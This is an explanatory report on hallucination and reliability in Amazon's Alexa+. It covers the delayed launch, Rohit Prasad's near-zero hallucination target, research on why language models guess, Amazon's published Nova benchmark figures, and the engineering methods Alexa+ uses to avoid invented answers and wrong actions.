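# Hallucination and reliability in Amazon's Alexa+

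## Why Amazon rebuilt Alexa and why the release slipped

Alexa is the voice assistant Amazon launched in 2014. People talk to it through Echo smart speakers and other devices, mostly to play music, set timers, check the weather and control lights. Amazon unveiled a rebuilt version, Alexa+, on 26 February 2025, about a year late. The old assistant (Original Alexa, from here on) matched requests to functions and answers that programmers had prepared. Alexa+ uses several large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it can respond fluently to requests nobody planned for. It can also hallucinate, which means presenting something invented as fact. In *Amazon races to transplant Alexa's 'brain' with generative AI*, a January 2025 Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, Rohit Prasad, then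 head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence team, said hallucinations had to be "close to zero".

### One request, two kinds of software

The original Alexa handled a request such as "Alexa, turn on the kitchen light" in steps. Speech recognition turned the sound into words. A second component matched the words to a function that a programmer had defined in advance (switch on) and identified the device the user meant. The software then sent the command to the lamp through an API, a defined set of commands that one program uses to control another. Amazon engineers described this design in *Just ASK* (2017), a paper on the tools that let other teams and outside companies add functions, which Amazon calls skills. The system relied on a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-coded rules, according to Goldman (2024) in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate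 AI*.

Original Alexa handled questions differently, using technology from Evi, a British start-up that Amazon had bought in 2012. The technology searched what The Irish Times calls "a defined universe of facts" for the right response, such as the day's weather.

This design was close to deterministic, meaning that the same input gave the same output. If the sentence about the kitchen light worked on Monday, it would set off the same command on Tuesday. But a consistent answer could still be a bad one. In 2023 GeekWire described a man who asked Alexa for a recipe to help his sore throat. Three times in a row, Alexa replied by asking for a dish name and ingredients. When he typed much the same request into ChatGPT, it suggested chicken noodle soup. That April, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, in essence, that the company was working on the problem.

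With an LLM, nobody has to write a rule linking the sentence to the lamp, so users can phrase requests more freely. A good enough model could act on "I can't see, turn it all on", an example that a former research intern on the Alexa team gave Goldman. But for the light to come on, the model's text has to contain a correct API call: the right command, for a device that exists in this house, in the format the lamp's software accepts. The model may word its output differently each time, and a small difference that would be harmless in conversation can break a command. In the technical account it published at the unveiling, Amazon acknowledged that LLMs often answer the same question differently and sometimes hallucinate, and wrote that this may be tolerable in chat "but not when you're controlling devices in your home".

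Alexa+ can hallucinate about the devices it controls as well as about facts such as historical events. It might send a command to a kitchen ceiling lamp that the household doesn't own, or tell the user that the light is on when it has sent no command. Latency, the delay between a request and the response or action, is a separate problem. A few seconds' wait matters little when using a chatbot on a screen, but it is long enough for someone in a dark kitchen to walk to the light switch.

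### Why the two were hard to join

Amazon's customers expected the lights, doorbells and music services they used through the old system to keep working, but the company's first plan seemed to be to replace that system outright. The Semafor journalist Albergotti (2023), who was in the audience when Amazon previewed the new assistant, wrote that the company was essentially scrapping the old technology for its in-house version of GPT. A former manager told Goldman he had come to think that Amazon would need to run two complete sets of software for a while, one for the old commands and one for conversation. His superiors did not want to hear this, and he said that when Amazon laid him off in November 2023, the message was still to "burn the bridge" with the old Alexa model.

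Amazon needed software to translate between Alexa's old systems and the new models, and building it became a big obstacle, The Irish Times reported. In *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*, Bloomberg's Day and Gurman (2025) attributed part of the trouble to Alexa's original design, which fetched pre-written replies from a database instead of generating answers. They also reported that, in internal tests, some Alexa devices stopped working after the attempted switch.

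Amazon could not easily fix the problem with more training. Alexa's staff worked in large divisions for the home, music, shopping and so on, and each wanted to fine-tune the shared model by training it further on its own kind of request. A machine learning scientist from the home division told Goldman that if his team improved the model's handling of lights and thermostats, it got worse at them again once the music team trained it on music requests. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, affects deep learning models in general. He said that finding the right balance among about a dozen divisions was "almost a lottery".

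### From the preview to early access

Amazon previewed the new assistant in September 2023. In its announcement, which was franker than the stage demonstration, Amazon listed the reliable use of APIs among the "unsolved challenges with LLMs" and warned that "Alexa will make mistakes". Dave Limp, then head of devices, nonetheless promised a free preview to anyone with an Echo "by the end of the year", according to Rev's *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript*. Day and Gurman reported that the company's internal target for a test version was early 2024.

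Engadget's *Amazon reportedly bumped back its AI-powered Alexa to next year* relays Bloomberg's report that Jassy quizzed a prototype about sports and it made up the score of a recent game. He and other executives still judged that the engineers could have a beta ready by early 2024.

One former employee told Goldman in June 2024 that the previewed system "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria", the tests a product must pass before launch. Amazon replied that it was testing the conversational feature with small groups of customers "on an ongoing basis".

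The next target was October 2024. In August, Bensinger's Reuters article *Amazon turns to Anthropic's Claude for Alexa AI revamp* cited five unnamed people who said that Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, would mainly power the new Alexa because it performed better than Amazon's own models. One of them said that early versions using in-house software sometimes took six or seven seconds to acknowledge a prompt and reply. Amazon's spokeswoman said only that the company starts with its own models and also uses those of partners. Bensinger's sources said the plans could change if the technology failed to meet internal benchmarks.

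The new Alexa did not launch in October, and at the end of the month Bloomberg reported that the deadline had moved into 2025. Tuohy (2024), in *Amazon's new Alexa has reportedly slipped to 2025*, relayed complaints from testers in the Bloomberg report, who found the responses slow and stiff. The new models could answer harder questions, but they also made Alexa more likely to fail at setting a kitchen timer or controlling smart lights, the jobs most people bought it for. By then, Amazon had closed access to the beta.

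The most detailed evidence came out on 18 November 2024. *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024) drew on more than a dozen pages of internal documents, written between August and early November, that Fortune had obtained. They referred to at least three target dates in 2024 for announcing the new Alexa, the last of which, 14 November, had just passed. In a November memo, employees wrote that latency "remains a critical issue requiring significant improvements" before launch. Testers had given the assistant a satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, against a target of 5.5.

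The documents also showed that Amazon expected to launch the new Alexa with just over 300 skills, compared with about 100,000 for Original Alexa. Employees saw a high risk that customers would resent paying a subscription for fewer outside services. The new version also could not run on devices owned by 3.8 million people, nearly a tenth of those who actively used Alexa through an Echo.

Amazon's spokeswoman, Lauren Raemhild, told Del Rey that some of the plans in the documents did not reflect what customers would eventually get, but declined to say which. She also said the job was harder than layering a new model on the old service, and that it was difficult to get LLMs to carry out actions reliably and without hallucinations. Del Rey cautioned that the documents were a snapshot and that Amazon might already have fixed some of the problems. The satisfaction score dates from nearly five months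 before anyone outside Amazon's tests could use the product.

On 14 February 2025, twelve days before the planned unveiling, the Washington Post reported that the public release had slipped again, by at least a month. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers*, the report was based on an internal memo and an interview with one unnamed employee, who blamed the delay partly on wrong answers to test questions. Tom's Guide's *Amazon's AI-enhanced Alexa reportedly delayed again* quotes the new date as "March 31 or later" and says Amazon did not want to risk customers' trust in a valuable ten-year-old brand by releasing an unreliable product. Day and Gurman describe the same concern inside the company, which thought it might have only one good chance to restore Alexa's standing.

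Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in New York on 26 February. It had presented a single custom-built model in 2023, but now presented a mix that included Claude and Amazon's own Nova models. iPhone in Canada's *Alexa+ Early Access Debuts, But Key Features Missing For Now* (2025) dates the start of early access to 31 March. Android Authority reported that an Amazon spokesperson spoke of a "small number" of customers, who had to own one of four Echo Show models, which have screens. Several features from the February demonstration were missing, including ordering takeaway by voice through Grubhub. Amazon said the missing features "don't yet meet Amazon's standards for public release", according to Vice, citing the Washington Post.

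### What caused the delay

Former employees put much of the blame on a shortage of training data. Alexa's customers had spent years speaking in short commands, so Amazon had few real conversations to train the model on and had to generate artificial ones. A research scientist who had worked on the model told Goldman that Amazon had trained it on 3 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text), compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, and had about 1 million examples for fine-tuning, compared with Meta's 10 million. He and another source also said the team lacked the newest chips. Amazon called the former employees' information "dated" and said it had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but that total does not show how many the Alexa team could use.

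The only named source for the complaints about organisation is Mihail Eric, who worked on Alexa's research side from early 2019. In *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* (Eric, 2024), he describes waiting weeks for access to internal data. His team once found that annotators had been mislabelling thousands of data points a day for months. Fixing the scheme would have taken months of approvals, and no manager stood to gain from it, so the team gave up. He also faults the skills system, in which each skill behaved like a separate bot and could not pass the context of a conversation to the next. His account is first-hand and specific, but he left in July 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it covers the organisation Amazon brought to the rebuild and not the rebuild itself. The evidence of rivalry between divisions during the rebuild comes from Goldman's anonymous sources,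 more than a dozen former employees. That is enough people to take seriously, though those who have left a troubled project are not a neutral sample.

The evidence for the other causes is just as uneven.

| Cause | Internal documents | Named people | Unnamed staff and testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latency | November 2024 memo, in Del Rey | Prasad | One source in Bensinger; a current employee in Del Rey |
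| Wrong or invented answers | Only an overall satisfaction score | Prasad; Raemhild | The Washington Post's employee; Bloomberg's testers; former staff in Goldman |
| Joining LLMs to the old software | Skills and device figures, in Del Rey | Raemhild, in general terms | Former staff in The Irish Times and Goldman |
| Shortage or poor quality of data | None reported | Eric, on the years before the rebuild | Former staff in Goldman |
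| Organisation | None reported | Eric, on the years before the rebuild | Former staff in Goldman |

Latency is the best-supported reason for the delay, because employees named it in writing as something to fix before launch. Hallucination also worried Amazon, as its executives and spokeswoman said, but the evidence that it held up the release on a particular date is weaker. For February 2025, that claim rests on a single employee, who said hallucination was "in part" the cause. The release date that employee gave proved correct, which is some reason to believe the rest of the account.

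"Hallucination" also has a broad meaning in this reporting. Tuohy quotes one of Bloomberg's testers, who complained of hallucinations that "aren't always wrong, just uncalled for". In the example, a question about a Super Bowl halftime show drew a long addendum about the performers' wardrobe malfunction, which was rambling but not invented. Del Rey defines hallucinations as "mistakes". If a kitchen timer fails, a tester can't tell from the speaker whether the cause was a hallucination, a badly formed API call or a fault in the translating software.

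The release slipped by more than five months after Bensinger reported Amazon's turn to Claude. This suggests that a weak in-house model, short of data and chips, was not the main problem, since a stronger outside model should have removed much of it. Claude still had to be connected to Amazon's old software, was not guaranteed to be fast, and could still get things wrong. Those problems probably account for most of the later delay, while the shortages of data and chips do more to explain why Amazon missed its first target, in early 2024.

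## Rohit Prasad's target of hallucinations close to zero

When Rohit Prasad set his target in January 2025, he had been at Amazon since 2013 and had spent most of that time on Alexa. He first worked on far-field speech recognition, which lets a device understand someone talking from across a room. GeekWire reported that he later became chief scientist of Alexa and then head of the Alexa business. In mid-2023 Amazon put him in charge of its artificial general intelligence team, which built the Nova models. The team also worked on the new Alexa, according to Fortune (2024), so Prasad was responsible for building some of the models his target covered.

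### What Prasad said

In September 2023, days after the preview, Albergotti (2023) asked Prasad in *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?* whether the new model hallucinated as others did. "All LLMs still hallucinate a bit," he replied. He said this was because LLMs work by predicting the next token, and that Amazon had gone to great lengths to ground the model (tie its answers to real data, such as which devices a home contains). He gave the example of a user who says "it's hot in here". An ungrounded model might suggest going to the beach, but Alexa should know about the thermostat and offer to lower the temperature by five degrees.

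Suggesting the beach is unhelpful but not false, so Prasad seems to have used "hallucination" loosely. He gave VentureBeat nearly the same example that month, except that Alexa should lower the temperature without asking. The difference matters for reliability because asking takes a few seconds but gives the user a chance to stop a wrong action.

In December 2024, Prasad spoke more generally, telling an audience that AI developers kept finding ways past technical barriers, Fortune reported. A month later, in the Financial Times interview in which he set the target, he also called hallucinations "still an open problem in the industry", according to The Irish Times. He said Alexa had to call on hundreds of outside services, which together received "billions of requests a week", and had to carry out actions reliably, quickly and cheaply. Amazon had built Nova partly for speed, cost and reliability,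 he said, to help applications such as Alexa "get to that last mile, which is really hard". He seems to have meant the gap between a system that usually works and one that people can depend on.

Prasad left Amazon at the end of 2025. Jassy announced the departure in a memo that Amazon published on 17 December, describing it as Prasad's decision and crediting him with twelve foundation models. Peter DeSantis, a long-serving cloud executive, took over a new organisation that combined the AGI team with Amazon's work on chips and quantum computing. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, cited two years of reports that Amazon's AI efforts were struggling as background, but neither she nor Jassy linked his departure to Alexa's error rate. Prasad later became chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to Boston University's *Rohit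 Prasad*.

### Three kinds of error

The published interview does not quantify the target, define a hallucination or explain how to measure one. The article describes hallucinations as "fabricated answers" and lists reliability as a separate hurdle. On that reading, an assistant that often failed to switch on a light, but admitted it, could still meet the target. A current employee quoted in the article set a broader standard, saying Alexa had to work "close to 100 per cent of the time".

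"Hallucination" could cover at least three kinds of error, and each needs its own test.

- **A false fact.** Alexa gives the wrong score for last night's game. Amazon could measure this by asking factual questions and checking the answers against a trusted source.
- **An invented device or account state.** Besides lamps that don't exist, this covers a day that Alexa describes as free when the calendar shows a dentist's appointment. A tester would need the household's own device list and records, as they stood at the moment of the request.
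- **A false report of a completed action.** Alexa confirms that it has locked the front door, but the door is still unlocked. To catch this, Amazon would have to compare what Alexa told the user with what the lock did.

The false report is probably the most harmful of these, because a user who hears that the door is locked has no reason to check it. After an error message, they could lock it themselves. A test of general-knowledge questions would not detect false reports.

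### What a small rate means at Alexa's scale

Suppose Alexa handles one billion requests a week, a cautious reading of Prasad's "billions", and a household makes 20 a day. These figures and the error rates below are illustrative, not measurements of Alexa+.

| Requests with an error | Errors a week across all users | Errors in one household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 million | One every 5 days |
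| 0.1% | 1 million | One every 50 days |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | One every 500 days |

Any of these rates could count as close to zero. At 1%, a household would encounter an error more than once a week. At 0.1%, it might hardly notice, but Alexa+ would still make a million errors a week, some involving locks, alarms or purchases. A former senior member of the Alexa team similarly told the Financial Times that at Amazon's scale, even occasional fabrications could happen many times a day and damage the brand.

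Errors are also probably not spread evenly across households, so the averages won't match every family's experience. A family with two lamps of the same name might hit the same fault every evening while their neighbours never see it. Requests with several steps are also more likely to fail. If a request needs five steps and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the request fails about 4.9% of the time.

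A low error rate also takes a lot of testing to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 randomly chosen requests without an error. Amazon has enough traffic to run such a test, but a reviewer who tries Alexa+ at home for a week won't make enough requests. If the error rate is high, though, a reviewer can easily show it.

### Why zero is easy to reach

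An assistant that replied "I don't know" to every question and declined every command would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. An error rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of requests the assistant answered or carried out.

Suppose two hypothetical assistants each receive 1,000 requests. One attempts 950 and gets 19 wrong, an error rate of 2% among its attempts. The other attempts only 500 and gets one wrong, a rate of 0.2%. The second assistant's error rate is ten times lower, but it leaves half the requests undone. Users might accept that if the undone requests were mostly obscure history questions, but they would not if the requests were for lights and timers.

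*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to this extreme, which uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The original Alexa had a similar design. Amazon wanted Alexa+ to take on the requests the original could not handle, but a model is most likely to guess on those requests.

### Why models guess

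Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and trace them to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Their argument turns on a simpler task: deciding whether a given sentence is valid or an error. Half of the test sentences come from the training text, which the authors assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. The model counts a sentence as valid if it assigns the sentence more than a certain probability. The authors then prove that

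*error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid sentences ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ*

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test sentences it sorts wrongly. δ measures poor calibration, the mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and how often such sentences occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, so a model that can't tell true sentences of some kind from false ones will produce false ones.

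A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, for example, and for each correct date there are 364 wrong ones, so the ratio in the formula is tiny. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the newer paper extends it to prompts and to models that can reply "I don't know".

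The result assumes that facts are arbitrary and that each has one correct answer, written in one way. Real training text also contains mistakes, which the authors expect to raise error rates. The result applies to a model that has had only pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and the authors reject the view that hallucination is inevitable in every system.

They argue that hallucination persists because developers reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains, on average, a tenth of a point by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Amazon reported scores for its first Nova models on several of the nine, including GPQA, a set of hard science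 questions, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. With a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above the threshold.

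The authors write that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the application and its users. This is less of a problem for Amazon, which knows what its application does. It could set the confidence threshold at 50% for choosing a song and far above 90% for unlocking a door. Alexa+ could also ask the user to confirm, rather than act or refuse.

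Applied to Alexa+, the theory fits false facts best. The model does not have to remember a household's device list from pretraining, because Amazon can supply the list with each request. But a model can still misuse information it has been given. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although the word was in the question and contains one D. Their framework also does not cover requests whose meaning depends on something unstated, such as "Turn off the light" in a room with three lamps. A home assistant must handle such requests all the time.

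The account of incentives is persuasive about scoring, since guessing earns more under those rules, but it is less certain how much of the problem this explains. The paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucinations, and companies also train their models on private tests whose rules outsiders can't see.

Prasad's description of hallucination as an "open problem" was still accurate at the end of 2025. That September, Kalai and colleagues wrote that the latest models still hallucinated. In December, Amazon's cloud division warned customers that a newly released Nova model might produce inaccurate content "because its output is probabilistic". Neither statement is based on measurements of the leading models of 2026, so they don't show how much smaller the problem has become since.

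### What Amazon has published

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) gives figures under the heading "Hallucination", but they measure how models handle commands rather than whether they get facts right. The figures come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can turn a request into a correct call to a piece of software. One score shows how often a model recognised that it had a suitable function, and the other shows how often it recognised that it had none and should make no call. The results date from November 2024.

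| Model | Recognised that a function fitted | Recognised that none fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nova Pro | 95.1% | 65.1% |
| Nova Lite | 97.6% | 49.1% |
| Nova Micro | 87.8% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 68.3% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 63.4% | 82.9% |

When no function fitted, Nova Pro called one anyway in about 35% of cases, and Nova Lite did so in about half. OpenAI's GPT-4o was more cautious, but it missed more than a third of the cases where a function did fit. These results show the trade-off between refusing and answering in the kind of task a home assistant performs. The scores in the first column are all consistent with a test of only 41 questions, so small differences between them mean little.

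The same test offers some support for what Prasad said about Nova's purpose. Nova Pro took 1.0 seconds on average, against 3.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the test, Nova Pro's function names and values matched the expected ones 90.1% of the time, compared with 70.0% for Claude. So Nova was fast and good at forming commands, but weaker at recognising when no command was suitable. These scores are for the models alone, without the checks that Amazon built around them in Alexa+.

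Amazon reported a test of factual questions in which each model also received passages from web pages. Nova Pro answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, close to GPT-4o's 52.0%. The remaining answers can't all be counted as hallucinations, because the published score does not separate invented answers from cases where the model said it didn't know.

The December 2025 technical report on the next generation, *Amazon Nova 2*, is vaguer about truthfulness. Amazon wrote that it had tested the models for "veracity" on internal benchmarks, but the main text gives no result. It does give scores for completing simulated customer-service tasks with software tools. Nova 2 Pro completed 65.2% of the airline tasks, 77.7% of the retail ones and 92.7% of the telecom ones, up from 14.0% in telecom for the original Nova Pro. The scores don't show how often the model reported success after failing a task.

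The contrast is sharper in *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), a service card from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that describes the model's uses and limits. AWS reports that the model responded safely to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to draw out harmful content, and to 95.8% of 1,400 prompts that invited bias. On truthfulness, the card says only that Nova models "perform well, given the intrinsic limitations" of the technology. AWS also describes a strict consistency test, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it answers every slight rewording correctly. The card gives no score for this test, though it measures something close to the reliability people expect from a light switch.

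No hallucination rate for Alexa+ turned up in these documents or in the technical account Amazon published at the unveiling. In that account, Amazon acknowledges an "inherent tension when balancing accuracy and speed". Amazon may well have a rate, since AWS says it assesses the accuracy and reliability of its generative AI services for their intended uses. But nobody outside the company can check whether Alexa+ has met Prasad's target unless Amazon publishes the rate, defines which errors it counts and discloses the share of requests Alexa+ attempts.

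## How Alexa+ was designed to avoid invented answers and wrong actions

Amazon has said much more about how it tried to prevent errors than about how many remain. Its engineers gave their most detailed account in a talk at re:Invent 2025, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The speakers included Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, and Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, posted by the user Kazuya on the developer site DEV Community, is a machine-made transcript of the talk. The argument is clear enough to follow, but the exact wording is unreliable. For example, the transcript has Rupanagudi describing a home camera pointed at "the football field", where he almost certainly said "food bowl".

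The bowl belongs to Daisy, his golden retriever. Someone comes in to feed her while he is at work, and he asked Alexa+ to tell him if she hasn't been fed by noon. He said he now gets a notification on any day the person doesn't come.

### From a sentence to a command

Alexa+ first has to recognise the words, then work out who Daisy is and which cameras the household owns. After that, an LLM makes four choices:

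1. **The expert.** This is Amazon's name for a tool that handles one kind of task. Daisy's request could go to the notification, reminder or calendar expert.
2. **The API.** Each expert offers several, and the model has to pick the one that creates this kind of alert.
3. **The parameters.** These are the details the API needs, such as a time, a condition, a frequency, a recipient and a message.
4. **The values.** Here they would be noon, no sign of a cream-coloured dog eating, every day, Rupanagudi, and some wording for the alert.

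Tran thought choosing the expert was probably the hardest and most important step, because the system can rarely recover from a wrong choice. If the model picked the calendar expert, it could get every later step right and still only create a daily calendar entry at noon, whether or not the dog had eaten.

He also said that errors compound, though he gave no figures. If each of the four choices is right 99% of the time, all four are right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). To get the whole request right 99% of the time, each choice has to be right about 99.75% of the time. These figures assume that errors at each step are independent. If the same vague requests tend to cause errors at every step, the errors overlap and the overall success rate is somewhat higher.

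Once the alert is set up, Alexa+ has to check the camera correctly every day. A missed alert would be hard to notice, because if Rupanagudi's phone stays silent at noon, he can't tell whether Daisy has eaten or the system has failed.

In its launch account, Amazon said Alexa+ could combine several API calls to handle one request, such as booking a restaurant and texting the plan to a friend. If a company has no suitable API, Alexa+ can navigate its website as a person would. This lets it handle more tasks, but each page or form adds another chance of error.

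### Giving the model the right facts

Rupanagudi said that when someone remarks "it looks dark in here", an LLM might reason at length about what the person wants, then try to turn on a light that the home doesn't have. Tran described a model that acts as if a household with five speakers has 67, and "plays" music on one that doesn't exist.

Amazon's main remedy is grounding, which here means retrieving data such as the household's device list and adding it to the prompt. For news, Amazon signed up the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and more than 200 other outlets. Daniel Rausch, the vice-president for Alexa and Echo, said in TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered* that the models also use "information experts" to gather facts, such as baseball news. Grounding takes time because the system has to find the data and the model has to process it. It also can't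 correct a wrong source or an outdated device list.

The Alexa+ engineers began by including sample requests in the prompt, each with the correct API call. They added another example whenever they found a bug, until accuracy started to fall. Some examples contradicted each other, and the model followed others too narrowly. Even a harmless-looking instruction, such as telling the model to use an API called "create reminder" to create a reminder, made results worse.

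Household data caused the same problem. A list of lamps helps the model handle "turn on the lights" but makes it less accurate at playing music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because fixing one kind of request caused trouble in another. Alexa's home and music divisions had faced a similar conflict when they trained a shared model. With prompts, the engineers could change the contents from one request to the next, so they removed many of the examples, redesigned the APIs to be self-explanatory and tried to supply only relevant context. But software then has to judge what is relevant before the model has fully interpreted the request, and if it leaves out the lamp the user means, the model can't choose that lamp.

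Amazon instructed the model to behave safely and also added safety checks on its inputs and outputs, an approach Tran called "belts and suspenders."

### Nova, Claude and smaller models

Alexa+ uses several models, partly because no single early model was capable enough to do everything. The team reaches its LLMs through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several companies, and can replace one with another while Alexa+ is running. Amazon also trains smaller, conventional machine learning models for requests such as "Alexa, stop", for which Tran said an LLM would be overkill.

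Routing each request to a suitable model saves time and money, but the router can make mistakes, such as sending a difficult request to a weak model because the wording looks simple. Tran said that running every model on every request and picking the best answer would use too much computing capacity, so the team combines several methods.

Sources disagree about how much of the work Claude does. *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI* (NBC Miami, 2025) reports that two unnamed people told CNBC that Claude was handling the vast majority of customers' questions and the more complex tasks in the launch demonstration. Amazon called the information "false" and said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, "including complex requests". Anthropic said only that Claude was helping to power Alexa+ and that its chief product officer,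 Mike Krieger, had led a team working on it.

Amazon's 70% figure counts conversations, most of which may have been easy, so Claude could still have handled most of the difficult ones. The figure is harder to reconcile with the claim that Claude answered the vast majority of questions, unless Amazon and the sources were counting different things. PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities* dates the CNBC report to 28 February 2025, a month before early access began. The figure therefore describes use before the release and is weak evidence about the current product.

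### Making it fast enough

The engineers started with standard techniques to reduce latency. As soon as Alexa+ detects its name, it looks up the device's time zone and the user's account. When it detects "let me know when", it can start choosing an expert before the user finishes the sentence. Tran said the team quickly exhausted these methods.

The biggest saving came from calling the LLM less often. The engineers merged narrow APIs into broader ones, so the model had fewer choices to make. This can also improve accuracy. If a request needs two choices instead of four, and each is still right 99% of the time, the success rate rises from 96% to 98%. But a broad API only covers combinations of actions that its designers anticipated, which brings back a little of the original Alexa's rigidity.

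The engineers also cached prompts, which means storing the model's processing of text that many requests share. This works only when the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so they put fixed instructions first and changing details last. However, the models gave more weight to text near the end, so the fastest order was not always the most accurate.

Another technique, speculative execution, runs two models on the same request. A small, fast model predicts which expert and API to use, and Alexa+ starts acting on that prediction while a slower, more accurate model works. This saves the user time if the slower model makes the same choice. Otherwise, Alexa+ discards the prediction and follows the slower model. The technique requires extra computing and risks a wrong action before the slower model finishes.

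Tran said this is acceptable only when a wrong call does no harm. The API must have no unintended side effects, or Alexa+ must be able to undo the action. He also mentioned idempotent APIs, for which repeating a call has the same effect as making it once. But a wrong call to an idempotent API can still do harm, for example by leaving a door unlocked. Looking up Rupanagudi's cameras early is harmless. Turning on the light in a baby's room may wake the baby, and turning it off again wouldn't undo that.

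The engineers also switched off chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Tran said their models took orders of magnitude longer to generate text than to read it. He acknowledged that written reasoning can make a model more accurate, but compared leaving it on to running a live service with detailed debugging logs. That comparison understates the loss, because written reasoning can change what the model chooses, while logs only record what a program does. Tran did not say how much accuracy Alexa+ lost.

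### Why Amazon made Alexa+ less predictable

Tran held commands to a strict standard, under which playing the right music on the right speaker only most of the time was "just not acceptable". But as the team tuned the system for accuracy and speed, it became "more and more robotic", so the engineers deliberately made it less deterministic. "Turn on the lights" should have the same result every time, while "I'm bored" might lead to music one day and a conversation about holidays the next.

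This is sensible as long as Alexa+ can tell which kind of request it has heard. For example, "It looks dark in here" could be a command or a remark. Personality can also affect factual answers. Tran said Alexa+ might tease the Yankees when answering a Red Sox fan, and that balancing an answer against embellishment was hard. Such a joke is harmless, but the more a model adds to the facts it has retrieved, the more chances it has to invent something.

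### What Amazon measured in video search

The talk contained almost no measurements of accuracy. *From Demo to Production* (Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam, 2026) provides some for Alexa+ video search on Fire TV and Echo Show devices. It is a short paper by Amazon employees, written for CIKM 2026, a conference on information retrieval. Its results don't cover lights, locks or general questions.

They argue that people judge a search by how hard the request looks. Someone who asks for a film by name expects to get it immediately, but may forgive a slow or imperfect answer to "movies for date-night?" Some requests look easy but are hard. "New Dean Potter documentary" seems to need only a person, a genre and a date, but Potter is the film's subject, not a member of the cast, and the catalogue has no field for subjects.

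Alexa+ therefore runs two searches at once. One matches the request against catalogue fields such as title and genre, and the other looks for similar meaning. If the field search finds a confident match, Alexa+ uses it, typically within 200 to 300 milliseconds. Otherwise, the results of the meaning search are ready. Alexa+ uses an LLM only when the request requires one. This speculative execution is safe because searching a catalogue changes nothing in the home.

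Before either search, a model labels the parts of the request. Small models trained for this task were roughly 20% more accurate than a much larger general LLM, which sometimes labelled "Marvel" as a title instead of a franchise. They were also more consistent. Mehta and colleagues measured "tag stability", the share of labels that stayed the same across repeated runs and rewordings, at 99.5% for the specialised model and 94.6% for the general one.

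To score the search results they used normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a list is ranked. Each result earns credit for its relevance, and the credit shrinks further down the list. Dividing the total by that of the best possible order gives the score:

*DCG = Σ relevance of result i ÷ log₂(i + 1)*

*nDCG = DCG ÷ DCG of the ideal order*

If only one film is right, the score is 1 when that film comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.39 when it comes fifth. Mehta and colleagues counted only the top five results, so the right film in sixth place would score 0.

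The evaluation compared a version of Alexa+ tuned for speed with one that also had the fallback search. It did not include the original Alexa.

| Type of request | Standard the authors set | Tuned for speed | With fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple (title, genre and so on) | Near-perfect | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Misheard or cut-off title | Near-perfect | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Misremembered title | Near-perfect | 0.58 | 0.65 |
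| Tone or plot | Tolerant | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Safety-sensitive (age ratings) | Zero tolerance | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The fallback helped most with safety-sensitive requests and with titles that speech recognition had garbled, such as "Life is Rough" for *Life is Ruff*. It did not help with requests about tone or plot, which matters because complex requests have grown from under 1% of Fire TV traffic to nearly 6% in two years. The results in the three "near-perfect" rows also don't look near-perfect.

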